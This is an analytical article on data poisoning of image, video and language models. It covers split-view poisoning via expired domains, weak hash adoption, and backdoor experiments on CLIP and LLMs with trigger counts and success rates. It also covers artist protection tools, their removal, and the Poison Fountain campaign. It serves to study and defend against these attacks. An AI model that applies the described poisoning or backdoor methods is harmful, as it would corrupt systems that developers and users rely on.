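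On these platforms, an attacker would have to be the uploader or take over the uploader's account. This restricts attackers more than a $60 purchase does, but it doesn't stop people from altering their own work, which they can do before uploading it.

### Checking the files against a hash

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for split-view poisoning. When collecting each image, the dataset's compiler also records its cryptographic hash in the list. This is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The downloader recomputes the hash from the file it receives and discards the image if the two hashes differ. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash under SHA-256, which they recommend, so an attacker who takes over a domain can only cause images to go missing.

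Unfortunately, the check also discards a great many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Identical to the original file | 1.1 million |
| Changed in some way | 1.8 million |

Requiring hashes to match would leave only a third of the dataset. Most of the 1.8 million changed files are probably the same photos in another size or format, since websites routinely recompress their images, and the search for past attacks found no poisoned pictures among them. In this case, the check would have discarded more than half of the available images without catching any known attack, so someone who wants the most accurate model has a reason to leave it off.

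Checking perceptual hashes would keep most of these images, because a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a website resizes or re-encodes a picture. COYO-700M includes one for each image. This check works well against accidental changes and would expose most placeholder notices and advertisements, but it does not reliably stop an attacker. Researchers have shown how to alter a picture so that its perceptual hash matches a chosen value, which is not feasible with SHA-256. A poisoned picture may also differ from the original only by a small mark in one corner, and perceptual hashes are designed to ignore such slight changes. Allowing a larger difference between hashes keeps more good images but also lets an attacker change a picture more without being detected.

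Neither kind of hash shows that a picture was sound when it was hashed. CC3M's birthday cakes would pass any such check, as would a picture that an attacker had posted before the crawl. The hash also has to be computed when the dataset is first collected. LAION had not kept the original files of LAION-400M, so hashes for that dataset can only come from a later download, made after some domains had already lapsed.

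### Where adoption stands

Before Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, only two small face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes of their images, and hardly anyone used the hashes. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. LAION had also published hashes for LAION-5B, but it computed them from the text of each image's URL and caption, so they could not show whether an image had changed.

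After the warning, SHA-256 hashes of the images were added to six datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The later CommonPool list also includes a hash for each image, as does Re-LAION-5B, the 5.5-billion-pair successor to LAION-5B, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. But the three datasets from 2023 in the table above were released without hashes, although the warning was already public.

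A published hash protects users of a dataset only if the downloader compares it with the file. About three quarters of the requests to the domains that Carlini and colleagues had bought came from one free program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the program that makes this comparison, but the documentation lists it as off by default. The program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image and stores it with the results, but it doesn't compare that hash with the published one unless the user turns the option on.

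The 2026 DataComp download suggests that large projects still leave the hash check off. Oh and colleagues used img2dataset, and the most common reasons they list for losing an image do not include a failed hash check. Judging by CC3M, a strict comparison after three years would have rejected a large share of the files, enough to be one of those reasons. They therefore probably accepted whatever pictures the addresses returned. However, a model wrote new captions for the pictures, so a changed picture would not have kept its old caption.

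Storing the images themselves avoids the problem, because every user gets the same files. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, partly because other people can change what an open web link returns. It can do so because all 12.4 million of its images are believed to be free of copyright. This is hardly an option for a collection of several billion photos that belong to other people.

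## How few deliberately altered images can change a model

An attacker who controls a few hundred addresses in a link dataset can choose the pictures that the next downloader receives from those addresses. Whether that is enough to change the model depends first on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### Kinds of poisoning

An untargeted attack lowers a model's accuracy in general. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input, such as a particular photo of a car, without changing its other answers. A backdoor affects any input that contains a specific trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks this way and notes that large networks can memorise odd examples without getting much worse at ordinary ones. Targeted attacks and backdoors therefore rarely show up in an accuracy test.

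In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing pictures worked in 96.7% to 100% of attempts. Accuracy on ordinary digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. On clothing, the largest drop was 3.3 points, when a fifth of the training images carried the backdoor.

Attackers can change the label, the picture or both. In a clean-label attack, they alter only the picture and leave the label correct. A person checking the example sees a frog labelled "frog" and approves it, but small changes to the pixels make the network treat the frog as similar to another image. *CBV* (2026) describes such an attack on models that answer questions about images. The attacker publishes a natural-looking dataset and waits for others to train on it.

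How well an attacker must disguise altered data depends on how the data is checked. Workers watched every clip in Kinetics, so poisoned clips would need correct labels. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated collections don't need them. LAION's automatic filter would still reject many pictures that don't match their captions, but it ran before release, so it has no effect on a picture that someone swaps in later.

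### Why models learn a rare pattern

Suppose a training set has a million captioned photos, and 300 of them have a small checkered square in one corner and a caption about basketball but otherwise show all sorts of things. A model that doesn't use the square might give "basketball" a probability of one in a thousand for each of the 300. That is a loss of 6.9 per photo, or about 2,070 in total. The model can remove nearly all of this loss by learning to associate the square with basketball. Doing so doesn't increase the loss on the other photos, because none of them contains the square.

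If 300 photos without the square had random wrong captions instead, the total loss would be about the same, but no single rule would remove it. The model would have to memorise each photo separately, reducing the loss by 6.9 each time, while training on thousands of correctly captioned photos of the same subjects would counteract that memorisation.

The adjustments to the model during training differ in the same way. The combined push of 300 examples is 300 times that of one example if they all push in the same direction, but only about $\sqrt{300}$, or 17, times if their directions are unrelated. In Peng and Jin's measurements, adjustments from randomly mislabelled examples had almost nothing in common, which fits the second case.

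Correctly labeled images also don't dilute the trigger the way they dilute ordinary label noise. If 300 of 10,000 dog photos have the wrong label, the model can still learn about dogs from the 97% that are labeled correctly. But the square appears only in the attacker's images, so everything the model learns about it comes from them.

### Poisoning CLIP with a few hundred images

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to test such attacks on models like CLIP. CLIP's design makes these attacks slightly harder. If a photo of a dog comes with a caption about basketball, training can move the photo's vector towards the caption's, or the caption's towards the photo's. Only the first change makes the model associate the photo with basketball. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the photo with several different captions that mentioned basketball,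 because training can move one photo's vector more easily than the vectors of many captions.

The targeted attack was tested on 32 models. Each test used a random photo and a random ImageNet category, and added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs, each consisting of the photo and a misleading caption, to the training data. Three such pairs among the 3 million in CC3M were enough to make the model put the photo in the chosen category 40% of the time. This is less surprising given that the model went through the data 30 times, so it saw the target photo with a misleading caption 90 times. The attacker must also have the exact photo in advance, and the experiment did not test whether a different photo of the same thing would fool the model.

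A backdoor took more examples because it has to work on photos the model has never seen. Carlini and Terzis put a checkered patch, covering about half a percent of the picture, on many different photos and gave them all captions about the same category. With 300 such photos in CC3M, or 0.01% of the data, the patch made the model choose that category about half the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

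In earlier research, clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers needed far more altered images, about 1% of the training data on average. For CLIP's 400 million training pairs, that would be 4 million images.

The danger also depends on how people use the model. Many developers train a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors instead of using zero-shot classification, which compares images with written category names. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail in a trained classifier, and they could not explain why.

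### A test on 400 million images

The 2021 experiments used CC3M, which is small, and let the attacker write any caption, which someone who buys an expired domain cannot do. Carlini and colleagues addressed both limitations by using LAION-400M. They searched the dataset for useful captions whose images were on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total, replaced those images in their own copy of the data, and trained a CLIP model on it.

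One goal was to make the model put a particular image in the wrong ImageNet category. The experiment used ten categories that appeared in several of the available captions, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time with 1,000 replaced images. The other goal was to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a particular image as unsafe, which an attacker could use to get a harmless picture blocked. This attack used captions whose original images LAION had marked as unsafe, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1,000 replaced images.

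A thousand images are about 0.00025% of LAION-400M, or one in 408,000. Someone who inspected 10,000 randomly chosen images would have a 2.4% chance of seeing any of the thousand. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled about 40 times as many images as the experiment used.

Most of those images would have the wrong captions, though, and a shortage of suitable captions may limit the attack more than money does. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched a million captions and found fewer than 30 usable ones for more than half of ImageNet's categories. Carlini and colleagues picked categories for which captions were available, so their 60% is weak evidence about categories that captions rarely mention. Both of their results also come from a single trained model, so they don't show how much success varies between training runs.

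This is still the strongest evidence that a small number of altered images can change a model, because the dataset is realistic and the attacker does not control the captions.

### Does the number needed grow with the dataset?

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Training set | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen photo, CC3M | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Chosen photo, YFCC subset | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
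| Backdoor, CC3M | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |
| Chosen image, LAION-400M | 1,000 | 408 million | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Safety filter, LAION-400M | 1,000 | 408 million | 0.00025% | Over 90% |

In larger datasets, it matters more whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of images. If it requires 0.01% of the data, an attacker would have to place 585,000 images in LAION-5B. If 300 images are enough regardless of the dataset's size, the attacker needs about 2,000 times fewer, and collecting more clean data offers no protection.

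Carlini and Terzis tested this directly on CLIP by keeping the number of poisoned images fixed and changing the size of the dataset. To save computing time, they did not measure how often the attack succeeded. They measured how similar the model considers two unrelated photos once both carry the trigger:

$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity of a pair of photos and $\sigma$ is the normal spread of that similarity. In one backdoored model, ordinary pairs had a similarity of about 0.1 and pairs with the trigger 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. The more similar the model considers two images, the more likely it is to put them in the same category.

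With 300 poisoned images, the score stayed about the same as the training set grew from 50,000 images to 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the score stayed about the same up to 1 million training images, then dropped at 2 million and 3 million. Up to 3 million images, the number of poisoned images matters much more than their share, but a small number can still become too diluted.

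The targeted attacks in the table are harder to explain by a fixed number of poisoned examples. Fifteen poisoned pairs in the YFCC subset succeeded less often than three in CC3M, although fifteen should have done better if only the number mattered. The two datasets differ in more than size, and with 32 models the rates correspond to roughly 6 and 13 successes, so chance may explain part of the gap. Yao and colleagues also found that YFCC needed more poisoned examples than CC3M. On both datasets, the success rate jumped once there were enough poisoned examples and then levelled off.

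Most other experiments on vision models cannot settle the question because they change the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so number and share rise together:

- In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for an object detector was a person holding an umbrella overhead. Success levelled off once such images made up more than 0.9% of the data.
- In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly with 1% of the data poisoned all worked at about 5%. The model was LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images.
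- In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of trigger had no effect at all on a similar model when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

These shares are hundreds or thousands of times higher than the one in the LAION-400M experiment. This does not necessarily mean the models are harder to poison, because developers usually adapt them on much smaller datasets, where 0.1% may be only a handful of images.

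The best evidence that an attack needs a nearly constant number of altered examples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

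The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely between attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to teach a language model a hidden rule for calling software tools. No run produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the study by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but this attack needed at least three times as many.

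Souly and colleagues suggest that an attack succeeds only after a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples. When they packed more poisoned examples into each step, the attack needed more of them in total. If that is right, the number of passes a model makes through its data also matters. The LAION-400M model made 32 passes, so it processed the 1,000 images 32,000 times. The same images would have far less influence on a model trained on a larger collection for only one or two passes.

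For image models, a fixed number is therefore a reasonable guess, not an established result. Carlini and Terzis stopped at 3 million images because larger experiments cost too much, and the LAION-400M experiment has results for only one amount of poison. A much better test would be to train on LAION-400M with 100, 300 and 1,000 images replaced, and then on a tenth of the dataset with the same numbers replaced.

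### How poison affects general quality

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They then compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

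$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $a$ was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training.

This was unexpected because simple theories predict $a = 2$. Corrupting a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data changes the model's parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where the error is almost flat, so a small change in the parameters raises the error by only about the square of that change. Halving the share of corrupted data should therefore cut the added error to about a quarter.

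Halder and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which each training example carries information about just one feature of the data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of examples that are poisoned, and let $\tau$ be the most that a single example can shift an estimate during training. If each feature has only two or three clean examples, one poisoned example can shift the estimate by about $\tau$. Few features receive any poison, so the average squared error is about $\varepsilon\tau^2$. If each feature has thousands of examples, every feature gets some poison, but the clean examples dilute it to a shift of $\varepsilon\tau$ and a squared error of $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$. With 1% poison and $\tau = 10$, the error is about 1 when each feature has few examples and 0.01 when each has thousands.

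A lower $\tau$ limits the effect of the poison but also discards information from rare clean examples. With the best choice of $\tau$, the damage grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ when data is sparse and as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ when it is ample. A smaller $q$ means that extreme examples are more common. For $q = 2$, reducing the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when data is sparse and 100 when it is ample.

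The exact results hold only for the simplified model, and Halder and colleagues present the connection to real language models as a hypothesis. They did not test image models or backdoors, and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor research does. But the mechanism suggests that more ordinary photos would not dilute a backdoor, because its trigger is like a feature with no clean examples. By contrast, general quality would depend mainly on the share of poison, so an attacker with 1,000 images out of 400 million could not noticeably lower it.

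### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates can obscure large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 training photos (1%), with changes too slight for a person to notice. Unlike in the CLIP experiments, the target photo was not in the training data.

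The attack was tested on 100 photos of planes, with each of the nine wrong classes as the target for every photo. The average success rate was 79%. For 59% of the photo-class pairs, the attack worked in all eight trials, while for 17% it worked less than 40% of the time.

To predict which photos would resist the attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks, each for 40 passes through the data, and checked after every pass whether the network classified the photo correctly. A photo's score, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of these 4,000 checks that it passed. The attack worked 47% of the time for the planes with the highest scores and 94% of the time for those with the lowest. It worked 22% of the time for one car that the networks almost always recognised.

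Dogs were easier to poison, and with 500 altered images the score made hardly any difference. The gap appeared as the attacker's budget shrank:

| Altered training images | Success on the most consistently recognised dogs | Success on the least consistently recognised dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 375 (0.75%) | 96.3% | 100% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 58.8% | 95.0% |
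| 50 (0.1%) | 26.3% | 66.2% |

In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photo and wrong class, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer, so some of the easy targets hardly needed an attack. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations from a later analysis of which wrong classes are easiest to induce. If the comparison above includes them, it exaggerates the gap.

The score also works better at the extremes than in between. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with success was only –0.14 for the main attack, but –0.51 for another. The score did not consistently predict difficulty on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues think the networks had too little data to learn those classes well.

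These results are a good reason to distrust any single success rate, including the 40% and 60% for CLIP, where targets may vary just as much. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the threat, because an attacker who can choose among many photos will pick an easy one, although one who needs a specific, easily recognised photo to be misclassified may fail. The attacker in these experiments also had the unusual advantage of knowing the training data, the network's design and the training method. Xu and colleagues note that attacks developed on a substitute model do much worse.

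### Larger models and later training

The vision models in these experiments are small by current standards. The CLIP model in most of Carlini and Terzis's tests had 29 million parameters, so the results might not carry over to larger models. The limited evidence suggests that size does not protect a model. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. Souly and colleagues found that size did not protect language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

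A more serious unknown is whether later training erases a backdoor. Companies often train a model on web data first and then on smaller, more carefully chosen data. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of later training with a trigger that made a language model switch from English to German. At least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. The backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

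Carlini and Terzis tested their CLIP models without further training on clean data. Their success rates therefore apply to models used as is, and the rates could be considerably lower for products built on those models.

### Video

Research on video started with action recognition. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a first attack that left the labels correct, followed by work that transferred triggers from images to video and also used effects specific to video, such as lag and motion blur. An uploader could plausibly add either effect without making viewers suspicious. The paper does not give poisoning rates for these attacks.

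In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked two text-to-video models, LaVie and Open-Sora. They trained each further on 1,000 captioned clips, 200 of which they had poisoned. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model produced the requested scene with unwanted content added, such as an offensive word split between the beginning and end of the video. Human viewers found that content in 80% to 94% of the videos. Single frames often looked harmless, so checks that examine one frame at a time missed the problem. The attack still worked more than 80% of the time after up to 100 passes of further training on a small amount of clean data.

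The researchers tried poisoning between 5% and 30% of the clips, and every version of the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time when 20% were poisoned. But the attacker in this scenario is a contractor whom the model's owner has hired to do the extra training, so he controls all the data, whereas an outsider can only upload videos and hope that a company collects them.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, studied a driving model that predicts the next few frames of a video. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of some training clips and left the next four unchanged. The rider vanished halfway through these clips, so the model learned to predict an empty road. When 5% of the clips were altered this way, the rider was missing from the predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. When 2.5% were altered, the rider was missing in 86.2%. A model trained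 only on clean clips also lost the rider in 18.8% of tests, so the backdoor accounts only for the increase above that rate.

A second program, trained only on clean data, used these predictions to plan the car's path. With 5% poisoning, the rider disappeared from the predictions and the planned path failed to avoid him in 86.2% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the clean version. The backdoor was only partly specific to its trigger. A rider in blue set off the false prediction 34.2% of the time, and a yellow bicycle did so 39.9% of the time. Shuai and colleagues tested one system and one trigger, and they measured planned paths rather than collisions.

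The poisoned clips came from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from vehicles, so a member of the public could not have added them by uploading a video. An attacker would need access to the recordings or to whoever prepares them. At a 5% poisoning rate, each training pass included about 1,700 poisoned sequences.

An ordinary attacker's public uploads are very unlikely to reach such shares of a large video collection. LaVie's original training set, Vimeo25M, has about 25 million clips, so 5% would be 1.25 million and 20% would be 5 million. Fox News is one of the more heavily collected broadcasters in The Atlantic's database, yet the 88,000 videos from its channels make up less than 0.6% of the 15.8 million total.

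An attack on action recognition looks more feasible if it targets a single action. Kinetics kept only one clip per video, so poisoning 5% of the 2017 set would take about 15,300 videos that all pass the workers' check. A clean-label attack on one action only has to alter videos of that action. Kinetics had about 766 clips per action, so 5% would be about 38 videos, which one person could film and upload. It is unknown whether 38 would be enough.

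If poisoning a video model depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, large generators could be vulnerable too, since anyone can upload 200 videos. BadVideo is poor evidence for this because its models went through the 1,000 clips 200 times. They therefore trained on poisoned clips 40,000 times, far more often than in a single pass through a large collection. The trigger was also in the caption. The clips came from Panda-70M, where models generate the captions, so an uploader could influence a caption only indirectly, through what the video shows.

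## Creators who alter their own uploads

Some people alter their own pictures or videos before a crawler collects them. They include photographers, painters and video makers who don't want a model to learn from their work, and people who don't want a stranger to identify them from a holiday photo. This still counts as data poisoning, but they usually want to keep the material out of training or be paid for its use.

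### Why they do it

Creators' main complaint is that nobody asked for their consent. Companies usually answer that creators can opt out, either through a list or through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist whose lab built several of the best-known tools, calls opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" in the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*. He argues that companies don't have to respect their own lists, that a creator can't prove a model trained on a particular work, and that small companies can scrape without offering an opt-out. Amazon's defence in the Nova Reel suit relied on the second point.

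The makers of Nightshade, one of these tools, say their goal is to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that buying a licence becomes a reasonable alternative (quoted by the artist sirielle in *Nightshade / The Glaze Project*). For photos of faces, the argument is about privacy. Clearview AI, a private company, trained a face recogniser on billions of photos scraped without consent. Emily Wenger, who co-led development of the face tool Fawkes, said "It's about giving individuals agency" in the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*.

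Critics object that altered pictures can harm people who never scraped anything, and that the tools used to alter them give users false confidence. How serious these objections are depends on what each tool does and how long it keeps working.

### What each tool changes

Fawkes, released in July 2020, makes small changes to a photo that shift the list of numbers a face recognition system computes for the face, while a person still sees the same face. If a company files such photos under the user's name, it links the name to the wrong numbers, so a later, unaltered photo from a street camera should not match. LowKey, from January 2021, works on the same principle. Neither tool has access to the company's network, so both compute their changes on known networks and rely on those changes having the same effect on other networks.

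The University of Chicago announcement reported that Fawkes was nearly 100% effective in tests against facial recognition systems from Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. The researchers supplied the altered training photos themselves in those tests. For Fawkes to work, according to the announcement, a user's altered photos must outnumber the unaltered ones online.

Glaze is a tool meant to protect artists from style mimicry, in which someone trains a public image generator further on one painter's work to produce new pictures in her style. It alters a painting so that the generator's internal features place it in a different style. *Glaze* (2023) reports that this disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% against countermeasures. The paper also acknowledges that a mimic can use works posted before the tool existed, and that making any such protection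 last is inherently difficult.

Nightshade is meant to make an image generator draw a whole subject wrongly. For example, an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog and has a correct caption, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for one prompt. They trained the finished model on 100,000 more pictures, about 0.1% of them altered. The result is weaker evidence about models trained from scratch on billions of pictures.

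"Unlearnable" images are supposed to be useless for training. In the original method, which Hanxun Huang and others introduced in 2021, a computer searches for changes $\delta_i$ to each picture $x_i$ that make its label $y_i$ easy to predict:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The added pattern is a deliberate shortcut. A network that detects the pattern already has a loss close to zero, so further training does little to teach it to recognize the face or the object.

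*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a different method that makes each picture resemble a wrong class. In a face recognition test with changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, accuracy on the protected people fell to 8%, about half the accuracy under the original method. The test favoured the protectors because they computed the changes on a network already trained on the same face collection.

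Video makers can add similar patterns to every frame, but platforms recompress uploads, which may damage fine pixel patterns. The evidence for these methods also comes mainly from still images.

### A posted photo cannot be changed later

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that altering photos cannot protect people from face recognition in the long run, however good the tool. The argument has four premises:

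1. The user moves first. Once a crawler has copied her altered photo, no update to the tool can change that copy.
2. The company moves second. It can store the photo and choose a training method later.
3. Faces change slowly. A model trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30, so old photos stay useful.
4. Recognisers keep improving, and a company that doesn't want to wait can use the public tool to build a recogniser that resists it.

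The alteration has to defeat every recogniser built over many years. A company with just one recogniser that resists it can train on the old photos and ignore any posted later with a better tool. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a new recogniser that resists a given alteration. The protection would then have a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of lasting ten years.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly tested the fourth. They used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each test, one celebrity altered all of the photos available for training, and the recogniser then had to name that person in unaltered ones. They repeated this with 20 people. Against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace, the tools worked: it misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The results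 for other recognisers were mixed:

| Recogniser | Fawkes, first version (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Protects (100% errors) | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP, retrained on faces | Fails | Fails | Fails |
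| WebFace, retrained on the tools' output | Fails | Fails | Fails |

For the last row, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran half of the celebrities' photos through the tools and trained WebFace to treat the altered and unaltered versions of a face alike. Its error rate for protected people was then no higher than for anyone else. They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of the altered photos with 99.8% precision.

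These results are strong evidence that a company can build resistance using the public tool, but weaker evidence that it can simply wait. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and OpenAI released CLIP the same month LowKey appeared, so these failures partly show that the tools don't work on every kind of network. In a separate experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested waiting more directly. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool four leading networks from 2015, and found that the changes also fooled other networks of that period but hardly affected later ones. However, they altered the pictures that the networks had to classify, not the ones used for training.

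Clearview's chief executive said the company could use Fawkes to improve its own model. Zhao replied in the University of Chicago's 2020 announcement that training on altered photos would corrupt the model, because the company would not know which photos were altered. But a company that alters photos itself knows which ones they are, and this is how the retrained WebFace succeeded. Microsoft may have done something similar. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes team reported evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft's Azure service had trained against the tool, and promptly issued a patch. A University of Chicago news item quotes Wenger describing the contest with Azure as a "cat-and-mouse arms race".

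Under the first premise, that patch could help only photos that users had not yet posted. The Celeb1M recogniser was wrong every time when all of a person's photos carried the new Fawkes changes, but only 6% of the time when half carried the old changes and half carried the new ones.

The two groups also disagree about the effect of unaltered photos. Zhao expected altered photos to work once they outnumbered unaltered ones, whereas Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photo could greatly weaken the protection. The type of recogniser probably explains part of the difference. Radiya-Dixit's group used a system that compared a new photo with every stored one and returned the name on the closest match, so one unaltered photo could be enough to identify someone. A classifier trained on all of a person's photos would depend more on the majority.

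The tests used tidy photo collections and only one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be for a real company. But most people already have unaltered photos online, and a company could use only photos from before the first tools appeared. False confidence in Fawkes could therefore harm people by leading them to upload photos when they would otherwise have posted none. BGR reported more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022, and the app was still available in early 2026.

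### Removing the changes from artworks

The argument applies to paintings, except that an artist keeps producing new work, while a face stays much the same for years. A mimic may want the artist's latest style, and a better tool can still protect her new work, at least for a while.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to undo the changes. One group published a removal method called IMPRESS, which the Glaze team tested in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). The team found that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who were not already well represented in the generator's training data, and that it made imitations of unprotected pictures worse.

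*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and found that simple processing, such as enlarging the pictures, made mimicry work again. The Glaze team had declined to share code with adjustable settings, so the test used the public app at its highest setting. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the team responded with statements about the attacks and with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant. The University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* page now offers version 2.2, but neither update protects pictures that someone has already copied.

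*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known removal method of 2025. The method learns from publicly available examples what the tools' changes look like, then detects and removes them. It detected pictures altered with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". Foerster has said the aim was to warn artists and work with others on better protection.

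Removing these protections has since become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models could remove the protection that six schemes add to pictures, and did so better than earlier specialised methods.

Nightshade's makers can still answer that they only wanted to raise companies' costs. Zhao told Scientific American that Nightshade could make training slower or more expensive, which might lead companies to pay for pictures, but how much it raises costs is unknown. If a detector is as accurate on ordinary pictures as LightShed was in its tests, it would wrongly flag about 200,000 out of a billion, and a company could discard those without noticing the loss. Artists get most of what they asked for if a company discards every picture it flags, and they lose only if it removes the changes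 and trains on the pictures anyway.

LightShed and the face detector are also evidence against the claim that filters miss poisoned content, at least when the poison comes from a public tool. Anyone can run the tool on thousands of pictures and train a detector on the results. Defenders can't do this when an attacker keeps his method secret.

Altering images also has some drawbacks for artists. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises anyone whose style others might mimic against posting images treated only with Nightshade. It suggests applying Nightshade first and then Glaze, but warns that the combination may leave more visible marks.

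### The campaigns of 2026

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has a more aggressive aim. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The organisers call AI a threat to the human species and think that regulation alone cannot stop it. They ask website owners to hide links to a stream of corrupted data, mostly code with logic errors, so the target is language models that write code.

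A plugin for the forum software Discourse connects the campaign to the complaint about ignored opt-outs. According to its page, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, the plugin adds hidden links to every page for visitors who have not logged in, while robots.txt tells crawlers to stay away from the linked material. Crawlers that obey robots.txt therefore never collect the poison. An artist can't limit Nightshade this way, because everyone who downloads the picture gets the same file.

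Poison Fountain's effect on any model is unknown. Landymore questioned how many sites would join and whether companies could easily filter the material out. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain* argued that many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and that poisoned web pages would not affect that stage.

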